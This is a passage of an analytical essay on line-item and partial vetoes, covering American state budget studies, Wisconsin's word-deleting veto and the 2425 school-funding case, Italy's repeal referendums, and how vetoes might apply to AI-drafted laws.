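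Holtz-Eakin then compared each state with itself in different years, to see what happened when control of the government changed. The item veto did matter in this comparison, mainly when a governor faced a legislature run by the other party but had enough allies there to prevent an override. The veto mostly reduced current spending under Democratic governors in that position, and capital spending under Republican ones. One estimated cut, of $22.25 per person, was about 10% of current spending. But the veto reduced the deficit in only three of the six political situations that Holtz-Eakin considered, and in some of them taxes rose.

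Governors who faced a hostile legislature but had enough allies to sustain a veto made up only about 14% of the sample. This may be one reason the long-run averages show so little effect, since an effect limited to those cases can easily disappear in an average.

De Magalhães and Ferrero (2009), in *Budgetary Separation of Powers in the American States and the Tax Level*, used data on 38 item-veto states from 1960 to 2006 to compare years in which the governor's party held just under half the seats in the state's lower house with years in which it held just over half. This method, a *regression discontinuity*, assumes that states just above and just below half are otherwise alike, because chance decides very close contests. When the governor's party passed half the seats, state taxes rose from about 5% to 5.67% of the state's income, an increase of 13%.

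De Magalhães and Ferrero argue that taxes go up when the governor's party takes control of the legislature because the item veto had been holding taxes down while the government was divided. A legislature has no reason to raise taxes to pay for benefits to its own supporters if a governor from the other party would strike out the benefits. Once the same party controls both branches, the governor has no reason to object. With a *block veto*, which can reject only the whole budget, a hostile governor would have to risk a government shutdown, and the legislature knows that the governor probably won't. In the nine states that had a block veto for some or all of the period, the study found no significant jump in taxes.

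The explanation is plausible, but the 13% estimate is less solid than it looks. The result is only weakly significant once the calculation allows for similarity between years from the same state. Using a wider range of close contests cuts the jump from 0.67 to 0.39 percentage points, which is no longer significant. Taxes in earlier years also jump at the same line, which suggests that the two groups of states may already have differed. The block-veto sample has only 292 observations against 1,712, so a real effect there could easily go undetected. *Separation of powers and the tax level in the U.S. states* (de Magalhaes and Ferrero 2015), the version published six years later, still treats the jump in item-veto states as causal.

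McCormack and Reingewertz (2018), in *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto*, concluded that the item veto has "very weak influence, if any" on governors' ability to shape budgets. They used detailed budget data and accounted for party control, governors whose party was in the minority, and the legislature's ability to override a veto. Holtz-Eakin had found effects under these conditions.

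An item veto can even make government larger. Douglas (2018), in *Maintaining Higher Taxes and Spending More With the Line-Item Veto*, studied five governors in four states and found several cases in which they used it to keep taxes and spending up. A governor can do this by striking out a tax cut, for instance, or a clause that limits a programme. Douglas chose unusual cases, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. They help explain why the average effect across all governors is near zero, because some governors' savings offset others' spending.

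Political conditions also influenced which states adopted the item veto. de Figueiredo (2001), in *Endogenous Budget Institutions and Political Insulation*, traced adoptions from 1865 to 1994 and found that fiscal conservatives tended to propose the veto when they controlled the legislature but expected to lose it, in order to restrain their successors. If those successors then spent heavily, a comparison between states could make the veto look useless even though spending would have been higher without it.

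### How legislators adapt

Small effects on budgets don't necessarily mean that the item veto is weak. In the pollution and sentencing example, a legislature that expects the governor to strike out heavier sentences has no reason to include them, so the governor gets the better outcome without vetoing anything. Brown adds that governors with an item veto may propose different budgets to begin with, so comparing their proposals with the final law can miss the effect. Most states also limit bundling through a single-subject rule for bills, so a state without an item veto is a poor example of what happens when nothing restrains an omnibus bill.

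Legislators can also limit an item veto by deciding how much goes into each item. Suppose a governor wants $6 million for a hospital and opposes $4 million for a stadium. If the budget lists them separately, the governor can veto the stadium alone. If it has a single line giving $10 million to "regional facilities", the governor has to accept the stadium or lose the hospital. Davis and Rafferty found no sign that Congress had done this in 1997, but they cite research showing that state legislatures had used this and similar devices for years.

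Some governors can reduce an amount as well as delete it, and legislators can respond by padding. If they want $100 million and expect a cut of 20%, they can ask for $125 million. The governor announces a saving of $25 million, and the legislature gets what it wanted. (Wisconsin's governors can delete words as well as sums, which makes this contest much stranger.)

A finer veto can also make bargains harder to reach. In the earlier three-way deal, each bloc got its own project and a net gain of 1. Suppose the governor belongs to Bloc 3 and can strike out the other two projects after the bill passes. Bloc 3 would then gain 5, while Blocs 1 and 2 would each lose 2. If they expect this, they will refuse the deal, and all three blocs will get nothing. The governor would do better to give up the power to cut, if that promise could be made binding.

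Members of Congress made a similar complaint in 1997, when some said that Clinton's cancellations broke the balanced budget agreement. Clinton answered that the first three provisions he cancelled had been outside the negotiations. A president can also use the item veto to protect local spending, by promising to spare a senator's bridge in return for a vote on something else. Davis and Rafferty thought that total special-interest spending might rise as a result.

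### When citizens hold the veto

A governor can tell legislators which items will survive, or agree to sign a bill if they change it. Citizens can't make trades of this kind because nobody can promise how a million voters will behave. Organised groups can threaten a petition, as Swiss parties and trade unions do, and legislators may offer them concessions to drop it. But a group that accepts can't stop others from collecting signatures.

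Legislators facing a citizens' veto therefore have to guess which provisions would lose a vote, and they will guess best about large, visible ones. Small favours are fairly safe, because hardly anyone would collect 78,000 signatures to stop a $4 million stadium. Clinton cancelled 82 items in a few months, whereas Oregonians had voted on only 66 referred laws in more than a century before May 2026. A popular veto by provision is a poor tool against the "pork" that Reagan wanted to cut, even if voters would reject every piece of it.

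Regrouping provisions would work against citizens at least as well as it works against governors. If petitioners could challenge only whole sections, Oregon's drafters could have put the higher fuel tax and the audits in the same section. A governor might notice this and object while the bill was still in committee, but voters would first see it on the ballot.

The evidence on state budgets is also a poor guide to what citizens would do to public finances. Most item vetoes apply to spending bills, so governors usually cut spending and leave the taxes that pay for it. Oregon's voters instead removed the taxes and left most of the duties in place. De Magalhães and Ferrero's model suggests why voters may find this easy. People are reluctant to reject a whole budget because they fear a shutdown, but rejecting one part seems to carry little risk when the rest of the government keeps running.

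Mistakes in a popular veto are also harder to correct. Congress restored the 38 military projects within five months, partly because Clinton had relied on outdated information when he cancelled them. If voters reject a provision because of a misleading campaign, legislators may be legally free to pass it again, but they would have to overrule the public to do so.

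## Wisconsin and Italy, where deleting words makes new law

Most American governors with an item veto can strike only spending items, but Wisconsin's governor can strike single words and digits. Italian citizens can petition for a vote to repeal a few words of a law. In both places, people have used deletions to make rules that no legislature passed.

Deletion can expand a law because laws contain limits as well as commands. For example, a law might contain the sentence "The city may build a car park of up to 60 spaces if residents agree." Striking the last three words lets the city build without asking anyone. Striking "of up to 60 spaces" removes the cap, and striking only the zero lowers it to 6. Someone who can only veto the whole sentence chooses between two results, while someone who can strike any of its 15 words has 32,768 versions to choose from. Nearly all of them are gibberish,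 but the person striking words needs only one that suits them, and becomes an agenda setter by choosing it.

### How "item" became "part"

Wisconsin adopted its partial veto to remedy bundling. *The Wisconsin Governor's Partial Veto* (Champagne, Duros and Kasper, 2019) traces the problem to 1911, when the legislature began to combine spending measures it had previously passed one by one. Governor Francis McGovern complained in 1913 that four-fifths of the session's spending, nearly $25 million, had arrived in "blanket bills" of 50 to 100 items, too late to send any of them back. He wanted the power to veto single items, but Charles McCarthy, who ran the state's legislative library, thought the legislature should go back to separate bills.

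In 1927 Senator William Titus asked the library to draft an amendment that would let the governor veto "items". The draft, which PBS Wisconsin credits to the library's new head, Edwin Witte, instead allowed the governor to approve appropriation bills "in whole or in part". Nothing in the drafting file explains the change. Voters ratified the amendment in November 1930.

Wisconsin governors at first made little use of the partial veto. Philip La Follette, the first to use it, had campaigned against the power and struck only whole budget items, according to Urban Milwaukee. Governors rarely made more than one or two partial vetoes in a budget until 1969, when Warren Knowles made 27. Tommy Thompson made 457 in 1991.

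The state's highest court first interpreted the amendment in 1935. It held that a "part" could be smaller than an item, as long as the remaining text was a "complete, entire, and workable law". It also suggested that a governor could not strike a part so closely tied to the rest that the legislature would not have passed the rest alone. (Oregon's judges ask much the same question about severability.)

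In the 1970s the court abandoned that second condition. In 1976 it upheld a veto that had turned optional local referendums on tax increases into compulsory ones. Two years later it upheld another. The legislature had let taxpayers give $1 of their own money to a political campaign fund, and the governor's deletions let them make the state give $1 instead. A dissenting judge, Connor Hansen, objected that governors should not be able to "write with [their] eraser".

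Governors then began striking individual letters, and in 1988 the court allowed that too, by 4 votes to 3. In 1990 voters passed an amendment that forbids making a new word by striking letters, a technique nicknamed the "Vanna White veto" (LeRoy 2021) after the woman who turns the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. In 2005 Governor Jim Doyle kept about 20 words from a passage of more than 700, forming a sentence that took over $400 million out of the transport fund. In 2008 voters also forbade making a new sentence from parts of two or more, a technique nicknamed the "Frankenstein veto" (LeRoy 2021).

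Both amendments banned a method of deleting text, but not the changes in law that the method could produce. A governor who wants to shorten a deadline from sixty days to six can't strike the last two letters of "sixty", but can strike the zero if the drafters wrote "60".

### School funding until 2425

Wisconsin limits how much each school district can raise per pupil from property taxes and general state aid. In 2023 Governor Tony Evers proposed raising the limit by $350 in the first year and $650 in the second, and by the rate of inflation after that. The Republican legislature cut this to $325 in each of the two years and removed the later increases. Evers then used his partial veto to change the legislature's text.

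| | Wording of the increase |
|---|---|
| As the legislature passed it | for the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year, add $325 |
| As Evers signed it | for 2023–2425, add $325 |

Evers struck the words between the two school years, along with the "20" and the dash in "2024–25", which left 2425. The limit now rises by $325 per pupil each year for 402 years instead of two, for a total of $130,650 instead of $650, though inflation will have made $325 trivial long before 2425.

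The more important change was to what happens if no new law passes. The legislature's version would have required Evers to win a new increase in every later budget, but the version he signed continues the increase until a new law stops it, and a governor can veto that law. The deletion therefore restored something close to the permanent increase that legislators had taken out.

Legislators needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. The senate voted to override it, but the assembly never voted. With all 33 Wisconsin senators present, 12 can keep a governor's rewritten text in force, whereas a bill with the same wording would have needed 17 votes to pass the senate.

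### Why the court upheld it

Two taxpayers sued. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025), four justices upheld the veto and three dissented.

The taxpayers did not ask the court to overrule its earlier cases. They argued first that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years, relying on a 1995 case in which a governor had crossed out an appropriation of $350,000 and written in $250,000. The court had allowed that change because the smaller sum was part of the larger one. Justice Jill Karofsky answered that the court had confined that reasoning to amounts of money that a governor writes in, and that Evers had only deleted text. Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed with the result for a broader reason, noting that the court had allowed a 1976 veto that made an optional referendum compulsory, even though a compulsory referendum isn't "part" of an optional one either.

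The taxpayers also argued that the 1990 ban on making new words covered new numbers. The majority replied that "10", unlike the word "ten", contains no letters. The court's 1988 decision had listed letters and digits separately, and the amendment that followed mentioned only letters.

Justice Brian Hagedorn argued in dissent that a veto is a power to reject. Both chambers had voted for an increase lasting two years, not one lasting until 2425. He complained that the majority had reversed the two branches' roles by letting the governor make a law that the legislature needs a two-thirds vote to block. He also pointed out that in 2020 the court had struck down three of Evers's earlier partial vetoes, including one that turned a fund for modernising school buses into one for alternative fuels. The majority did not treat that decision as a precedent because no majority of the justices had agreed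 on the reason for it.

The majority is convincing about the 1990 amendment, whose drafters could easily have added the word "digits". Hagedorn is more convincing about what voters thought they were approving in 1930. But his objection that nobody voted for the new text is too broad, because it applies to any partial veto, including Clinton's cancellations.

Hagedorn therefore has to distinguish rejecting a proposal from inventing one, and good drafting can obscure the difference. Suppose the legislature had written one sentence raising the limit by $325 a year and another ending the increase in 2025. Evers could have made the increase permanent by striking the second sentence, without deleting any digits, and described this as rejecting a single proposal, the end date. The 1935 condition handles this case better, because a legislature that had just removed permanent increases would plainly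 not have passed this one without an end date. But judges applying that condition must reconstruct a political bargain, and they won't often have such clear evidence.

### A third amendment

The majority listed ways the legislature could respond, such as keeping policy out of appropriation bills. Another decision in 2025 made that option more useful. Evers had partially vetoed a bill that created a framework for literacy spending but allocated no money. Newsday reports that the court ruled those vetoes unconstitutional because governors can partially veto only bills that spend money.

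Legislators also put another amendment to the voters. It forbids a governor to use the partial veto to create or increase a tax or fee, or to "authorize the creation or increase" of one, according to the Village of Somers' *Type C Notice of Referendum* (2026). The ban on authorising increases matters because Evers had not raised any tax directly but had allowed school districts to do so. Voters approved the amendment on 3 November 2026 with about 51% of the vote, according to *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments* (Redman, 2026). It restricts only future vetoes, so the increase to 2425 stays until another law ends it.

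The amendment would not have stopped an even longer extension by Scott Walker, a Republican governor. In 2017 the legislature barred school districts from seeking extra money for energy projects until "December 31, 2018". Walker struck three characters and a space, leaving "December 3018". Because that veto kept taxes down, a governor could still do the same today. Wisconsin now restricts deletions that raise taxes more than deletions that hold them down.

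After the 2023 veto, some legislators also circulated an amendment that would limit governors to vetoing entire sections of a bill or reducing sums of money. It would have stopped both extensions, but it would also have made the veto about as coarse as Oregon's referendum on five sections.

### Repeal by petition in Italy

Article 75 of the Italian constitution lets citizens vote to repeal all or part of a law. A referendum requires signatures from 500,000 voters or a request from five regional councils. Repeal requires a majority of the votes cast and turnout of more than half the electorate. Tax and budget laws, amnesties and laws ratifying treaties are exempt, so Italians could not have used this power on a bill like Wisconsin's.

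The Italian power is also broader because petitioners can choose a law of any age, while a governor can cut only a bill awaiting signature. The first of these votes, in 1974, was an ordinary vote on vetoing a whole policy. Italians decided whether to repeal the law on divorce, and 59% voted to keep it. The vote of 18 April 1993 on Senate elections was very different.

The Senate had 315 elected seats and 238 single-member districts. Under a law of 1948, a candidate won a district outright only with at least 65% of the vote. Hardly anyone managed it, so nearly all seats went to parties in proportion to their votes in each region. Petitioners proposed to delete several phrases. In translation, the most important cut looked like this:

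| | Who wins a district |
|---|---|
| Before | the candidate with the most valid votes, provided they are at least 65% of the total |
| After | the candidate with the most valid votes |

Without the threshold, the leading candidate in a district would win the seat, even with 30% of the vote. Simple plurality would fill 238 seats and leave 77 for proportional distribution, turning a proportional system into a mainly majoritarian one. About 83% of voters approved the deletion, on a turnout of 77%. Parliament then wrote new laws for both chambers, with roughly three-quarters of the seats in single-member districts.

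A Constitutional Court rule forced the petitioners to cut this precisely. A Senate election must always be possible, even if parliament does nothing after the vote, so a referendum has to leave behind an electoral law that works immediately. Nobody could petition to repeal the whole Senate law and let parliament write another. Petitioners can therefore change an electoral law by referendum only if they can find words to delete that leave a different working law. Wisconsin's requirement of a "complete, entire, and workable law" rewards the same skill. Both courts meant to prevent chaos, but requiring the remainder to work encourages people to use a veto to write new law.

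### Questions with a single logic

Italy's Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) reviews petitions before the vote. In *Sentenza 16/1978* (1978), it added conditions that do not appear in Article 75 of the constitution. One of them, *homogeneity*, excludes any question that combines unrelated demands without a "rationally unitary" basis. Carnevale (2016) explains that the court considers a Yes-or-No vote free only if the question has such a basis. Azzariti (2005) lists the requests that the court rejected under its new criteria, including one to repeal 97 articles of the penal code in a single vote.

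This is Italy's version of unity of subject matter, and it protects voters against bundled repeals like that of the four tax increases in Oregon. Some scholars dislike its origins in the 1978 judgment, which Caruso calls the "original sin" in *La ragione referendaria e i suoi giudici*. The rule also binds petitioners more tightly than parliament. Carnevale discusses whether a broad constitutional reform could go to voters in pieces, but in December 2016 Italians had to vote on the government's reform as a whole, and 59% rejected it.

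The homogeneity requirement does little to stop deletions from creating new rules, because a question on a single matter can still do so. The 1993 question, for example, dealt only with how to fill Senate seats. The court has therefore developed a separate limit on *manipulative* questions, which use deletions to make a rule that isn't already in the law. In *Preservare il referendum abrogativo*, Brancati connects this limit to the nature of the Article 75 vote, which allows citizens only to repeal.

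The court cannot ban every deletion that creates new law, because such a ban would have ruled out the 1993 vote. In a 1997 ruling on advertising by the public broadcaster RAI, it held that petitioners may remove an exception or condition so that an existing rule covers more cases, but may not join fragments into a rule that is foreign to the law they came from. On this basis, the court in 2022 blocked a question that would have let citizens sue judges directly for damages. The existing law let them sue only the state.

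In early 2025 the court allowed a question on citizenship. Most adult foreigners from outside the EU had to live in Italy for ten years before applying, but adults adopted by an Italian needed only five years after the adoption. Petitioners wanted to repeal the ten-year rule and delete the references to adoption from the five-year rule.

| | Who may apply after five years' legal residence |
|---|---|
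| Before | an adult foreigner adopted by an Italian citizen, counting from the adoption |
| After | an adult foreigner |

A special rule for a small group would have become the general rule. Parliament had never approved five years for everyone, but the five-year period already appeared whole in the law. About 65% of voters in June 2025 supported the change, but it failed because turnout was only around 30%.

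### The same cuts under both sets of rules

Wisconsin restricts how a governor may delete text, while Italy examines the law that remains. The table applies each approach to deletions from both places, ignoring the rules on which kinds of law people may challenge. It also includes a 2022 Italian question on killing a person who consents. One sentence of the penal code set a prison term for this, and a later one applied the murder provisions if the victim was, for example, a minor. The petitioners' deletions would have joined the two sentences, leaving only the cases in the later one as crimes.

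| Deletion | Wisconsin's limits before November 2026 | Italy's limit on manipulative questions |
|---|---|---|
| School funding until 2425 | Allowed | Probably barred |
| School energy projects until 3018 | Allowed | Probably barred |
| Senate districts without the 65% threshold | Allowed | Allowed |
| Citizenship after five years | Allowed | Allowed |
| Killing with consent | Barred, because it joins parts of two sentences | Blocked in 2022, but for leaving human life without enough protection |

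Italy's approach does better on the two Wisconsin vetoes. Neither bill contained a rule that ran to 2425 or 3018, and the governors created those dates by deleting digits and joining the ones that were left. Homogeneity alone would not have blocked the vetoes, since each concerned one matter. But the Italian limit would block this use of digits more reliably than it would block a longer duration achieved by other deletions. A petitioner who removed the end date from a two-year increase could argue that an existing rule now lasted longer, and would have a fair chance of success.

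Wisconsin's limits are easier to apply than Italy's because anyone can check whether a veto strikes letters or joins sentences. Whether a rule is "foreign" to a law depends on how abstractly a judge describes that law, the same problem that arises in American single-subject cases. A judge will see the 1993 deletion as an extension of the 1948 law if he or she describes that law as a way of electing senators by district, but as a new law if he or she describes it as a proportional system. Hagedorn's position would probably have kept the question off the ballot, because no Italian parliament had voted for a Senate elected mainly by plurality.

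The size of a cut is also a poor guide to its effect. Removing one condition changed how Italy filled three-quarters of its Senate, while striking a whole section might only end a small grant. A rule that allowed vetoes only of entire sections would have prevented the 2425 veto, but also the 1993 reform, because the Senate law would not have worked without the section that decided who won a district.

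The 1993 deletion has a better claim to legitimacy than Evers's because a large majority of voters approved its result before it took effect. But an Italian ballot paper lists the articles and words to be deleted, and voters have to work out what will remain. Printing the resulting rule beside the old one, as in the tables above, would help.

Deletion limits voters' choices because it can produce only what the old wording contains. In 1993, some Italians may have preferred to lower the threshold from 65% to 50%, with seats allocated proportionally wherever no candidate reached it. No petitioner could offer them that, because even deleting individual digits can turn 65 into only 6 or 5.

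## AI-drafted policy, vetoed whole or by provision

Petitioners who want to do more than delete text must write their own, and anyone with a chatbot can now do that in minutes. Governments have also begun to use AI to draft laws and regulations. AI drafting makes long packages easier to write, but it may also make them easier to split into separate parts.

### What AI drafts now, and who approves it

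In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, sent ChatGPT a 289-character request. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT produced a bill exempting residents from paying to replace stolen water meters. The council passed the bill unanimously and the mayor signed it. Rosário revealed how he had written it only afterwards. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News, that if he had said so earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, call the ordinance the first known AI-written law. They add that Ohio has been using an AI tool since 2020 to revise its administrative law.

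The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. In April 2025 its Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a system that connects laws with court rulings and public services and suggests changes. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* projects that it will speed up lawmaking "by up to 70 percent". The system was still in development in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, hopes to offer it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. Ministers have already approved another system, which Al Amir (2026) describes in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* as 32 AI assistants that will analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to the Cabinet.

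Congress authorizes US federal agencies to write detailed regulations. ProPublica found in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The sample it produced seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. Most agencies use AI more modestly. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes several that use or test it mainly to sort public comments.

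People still approve the texts in each of the main cases:

| Text | AI's part | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre's ordinance | Wrote the bill from a short request | City council and mayor |
| UAE laws | Will find gaps and suggest drafts, if the plan holds | Specialists review drafts, and officials decide |
| US transportation rules | Drafts proposed rules | Department staff, then a White House office that reviews regulations |

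That approval means more when the people giving it have the time and knowledge to judge the draft. The councillors in Porto Alegre read a short bill on one subject, and would probably have noticed anything strange. The transportation department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts ready for White House review in 30 days and told colleagues, "We want good enough." The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes these plans, warns that another tool, SweetREX, could draft both proposed and final rules, and that the agency could decide whether a human approves them.

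The UAE's written policy is stricter, describing a framework in which humans remain the decision-makers "at every critical point" (UAE Government, 2026). But Emiratis have no popular veto, and Americans cannot petition for a vote on a federal regulation. Officials in both countries can therefore approve AI-drafted rules without any risk that voters will reject them.

### Citizens as editors

In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that elections make citizens, at best, indirect authors of the law. He argues that they also need to be its editors, able to contest what others have written, or the government can ignore interests it ought to consider. This is a reason to want more than approval by officials, and it applies to AI-drafted law too. Few citizens have ever drafted a statute, so they need the editor's role whether a civil servant or a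 computer writes the text.

Pettit's argument gives weaker support to popular vetoes than it first seems. His editors mostly take complaints to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, because a minority that has lost one majority vote gains little from another. In a similar spirit, Al Hammadi proposed that if an AI agent issues business licences, applicants should know who is responsible and be able to object to a wrong or biased decision. That would protect an applicant from an error in one case, but would not let the public challenge the licensing law itself.

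The editor metaphor is still useful for comparing vetoes. A newspaper editor can reject an article, cut a paragraph, or ask for changes, while most voters in a referendum can only reject the whole measure.

### Why laws may get longer

Sanders and Schneier expect AI to make laws more complex. They argue that legislators already want more detail than their staff can supply, and that lobbyists fill the gap by drafting text for free. Gridlock adds to the demand, because a bill on any subject may be the only chance in years to change the law. AI lets a small office write as easily about farm machinery as about street lighting, and in more detail than before.

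There is some evidence for this demand. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of US laws from 1993 to 2014, which found that major laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled Congress and the presidency. But the study measured complexity by how precisely Congress divided power among agencies and officials, and a law can be very complex in this sense and still have a single subject. The claim that AI will produce more detailed laws is therefore better supported than the claim that it will produce more omnibus bills, though both are forecasts about AI's effect.

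Small riders are a more specific worry. The Washington Times (2023) reports an earlier warning from Sanders and Schneier that lobbyists could use AI to write tiny changes that legislators would struggle to spot in a large bill they felt they had to pass. The tax exemption attached to the road repair was easy to see, but a version that changed one definition on page 900 might be worth just as much to the industry and be harder to notice.

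AI can also help with reading long bills, and Sanders and Schneier expect legislators to use it to question them and look for loopholes. Easier drafting doesn't have to produce long bills, because an office that can write one act with twelve provisions can write four shorter acts with nearly the same effort. Drafters will often still prefer the single act if it helps them pass something unpopular, but they will find it harder to claim that they had no time to write separate ones.

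The number of texts may cause as much trouble as their length. Zerzan described the aim as "flooding the zone". If drafting takes minutes but a challenge still takes tens of thousands of signatures, most texts will never be put to a vote, whether the veto applies to whole texts or single provisions.

### A housing act with twelve provisions

Suppose an AI system drafts a housing act, and a legislature passes it. The act has twelve provisions in four blocks:

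| Block | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Public housing | 1. Build 10,000 homes for rent. 2. Tax empty homes to pay for them. 3. Set up an agency to buy land. |
| Renting | 4. Cap rent increases at 3% a year. 5. Exempt buildings less than 15 years old. 6. Create a tribunal for disputes about the cap. |
| Planning | 7. Allow six-storey buildings near stations. 8. Give councils 90 days to decide on permits. 9. Charge developers for schools and drains. |
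| Energy | 10. Require insulation in rented homes. 11. Give landlords grants for it. 12. Hire inspectors. |

If voters can remove any of the 12 provisions, there are 4,096 possible outcomes, because each provision either stays or goes. If they can remove only whole blocks, and there are four blocks, there are 16. Suppose each unit they vote on independently has a 90% chance of surviving.

| Unit of the veto | Possible results | Chance that the act survives intact | Average number of provisions that survive |
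|---|---|---|---|
| Whole act | 2 | 90% | 10.8 |
| Block | 16 | 66% | 10.8 |
| Provision | 4,096 | 28% | 10.8 |

The chance that the whole set survives is 0.9 raised to the number of units, so it falls from 0.9⁴ for blocks to 0.9¹² for provisions. The last column is the same in every row, so larger units don't save more of the act on average. With larger units, the act loses provisions less often but loses several at once.

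A veto by block prevents mismatches, such as the 10,000 homes surviving without the tax that pays for them. With a veto by provision, the chance of that is 9%.

The 66% depends heavily on the assumption that a block is as likely to survive as a single provision. But a block contains three provisions that voters might dislike, and if it fell whenever they would have rejected any one of them, it would survive only 73% of the time. The act would then survive intact 28% of the time, the same as with a veto by provision, but an average of only 8.7 provisions would remain instead of 10.8. A block can also be more likely to survive than some of its provisions would be alone, since voters may accept the tax on empty homes to get the new homes.

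The result also depends on whether votes on the twelve provisions are independent. In Chile, opinion of the president and the convention affected support for the whole draft, and distrust of AI could do the same to the housing act. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) cites a survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries in which 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The thesis also mentions the "AI Mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, which received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Neither case involved AI that only writes drafts for humans to approve, so the reaction to the housing act might be much milder. But if one shared attitude decided every vote, the provisions would all survive or all be vetoed, and the act would survive intact 90% of the time under any of the three vetoes.

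The example also assumes that all twelve provisions face a vote, but Oregon's petitioners challenged only five of 102 sections. If petitioners challenged two provisions of the housing act in separate votes, the act would survive intact 81% of the time.

Finally, an act's survival is good only if the act is good. If Provision 9 secretly exempted one large developer from the charge, a 66% chance of keeping the whole act would also be a 66% chance of keeping that exemption.

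### Five ways to challenge the act

Voters could veto the whole act, any provision or declared blocks of provisions. Alternatively, petitioners could choose which parts to challenge, and the legislature would be free to withdraw the rest. Petitioners could also write a rival draft instead.

| Design | Who controls the boundaries | What a successful challenge can cost | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
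| Whole act | Drafters | Every popular provision | Drafters add riders |
| Any provision | Drafters, through the way they number the text | A bargain, or something another provision needs | Drafters merge clauses, and opponents strike out taxes or exemptions |
| Declared blocks | Drafters, subject to review | Good provisions in the same block | Drafters invent links |
| Chosen parts, with withdrawal of the rest | Petitioners, then the legislature | The chosen parts and possibly everything else | Petitioners combine unpopular parts, and legislators threaten popular ones |
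| Rival draft | Petitioners | The bargain behind the original | Petitioners keep benefits and drop costs |

The evidence on these designs comes from laws that people wrote, and some of the designs have hardly any track record. The discussion of AI-drafted acts below is mostly argument.

Vetoing a whole act is less of a setback when AI can draft a replacement quickly. If voters rejected the housing act because of the rent cap, the legislature could vote on a version without the cap within weeks. But it might not know that the cap was the reason. After the 2022 defeat in Chile, politicians had to rely on polls to work out why voters had rejected the proposal, and faster drafting would not have made the reasons any clearer.

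Letting voters veto any single provision gives them the most control, but it also does the most damage to connected provisions. Someone who wanted stricter rent control could petition against Provision 5, which exempts new buildings from the 3% cap. Deleting it would extend the cap to those buildings, so the veto would create new law, as deletions have in Wisconsin and Italy. Builders might then cancel some of the flats that the planning block was meant to encourage.

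Drafters could prevent this by putting the exemption in the same provision as the cap, which would be reasonable here. But they could protect a favour to a developer from a veto in the same way, unless someone else divides the text into provisions.

*Declared blocks* make drafters state these links. The Swiss government has done something similar with its four EU decrees, three of which depend on the first passing but not on each other. The housing act could use the same one-way condition. The rent tribunal is pointless without the cap, so it should take effect only if the cap does. The cap could work without the tribunal, because ordinary courts could hear disputes. Treating all three renting provisions as inseparable would hide that difference.

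Someone has to check for false links, and a reviewer can do this by asking an AI to redraft the act without the suspect provision. If the redrafted act works, the drafters cannot justify the link on legal grounds. This test would easily catch an unrelated tax exemption, but it would be less useful when the link is political. For example, tenants' groups might have accepted taller buildings only in return for the rent cap. Each provision would work without the other, and the text would not reveal the deal. Legislators would have to declare it and defend it in public, as Swiss parties did with the tax and pension deal.

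With *withdrawal*, petitioners choose what to challenge, and the legislature decides afterwards whether to keep the rest. An inseverability clause has a similar effect, but that decision is made before anyone knows which part will be removed. Suppose voters reject the tax on empty homes. With a right of withdrawal, the legislature could cancel the 10,000 homes it can no longer afford and keep the insulation grants.

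The legislature could also threaten to cancel the grants if the petition succeeds. A sensible limit would allow it to withdraw only provisions it had listed as dependent before anyone collected signatures, and only within a month of the vote. The right to withdraw provisions should belong to the elected members who passed the act, even if software wrote it, because voters can hold them accountable for a spiteful withdrawal at the next election.

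A *rival draft*, as in Bern's constructive referendum, lets petitioners make changes that deletion cannot, such as a rent cap of 5% instead of 3%, or an exemption for 10 years instead of 15. AI should help most here, because petitioners no longer need a team of lawyers to produce a competent text. They may still misuse this option, for example by keeping the 10,000 homes and dropping the tax. Requiring a rival draft to include enough revenue to cover its spending would prevent this.

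Easy drafting could also produce too many rival proposals. One act and nine rivals would give voters 45 pairs to compare. A signature requirement like Bern's would matter more than before, since writing the text would no longer deter anyone.

### Drafters who can predict the vote

AI may help drafters as much as it helps their critics. A drafter can add riders until the decisive voter is barely better off than under the old law, but normally doesn't know exactly where that limit is.

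Suppose the drafters of the housing act think the decisive voter gains either 2 or 4 from it, with equal chances. Each rider reduces that gain by 0.5, and the drafters value the act itself as much as five riders. The act would pass with three riders in either case, but with seven only if the voter gains 4. Adding seven gives the drafters an average of 6, against 8 for adding three, so they add three. If they could use a model to learn the voter's true gain, they would add three riders when it was 2 and seven when it was 4.

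| | Riders if the voter gains 2 | Riders if the voter gains 4 | Average riders | Decisive voter's average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters have to guess | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Drafters can predict | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 |

The act passes every time in both rows, so the referendum results would look the same. Better prediction would transfer most of the decisive voter's benefit to whoever wanted the riders.

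A veto by provision would stop this if people used it. Drafters with a good model could respond by choosing riders too small to provoke a petition. Opponents could also use a model to find the provisions a majority would strike out, but they would start after the drafters had finished.

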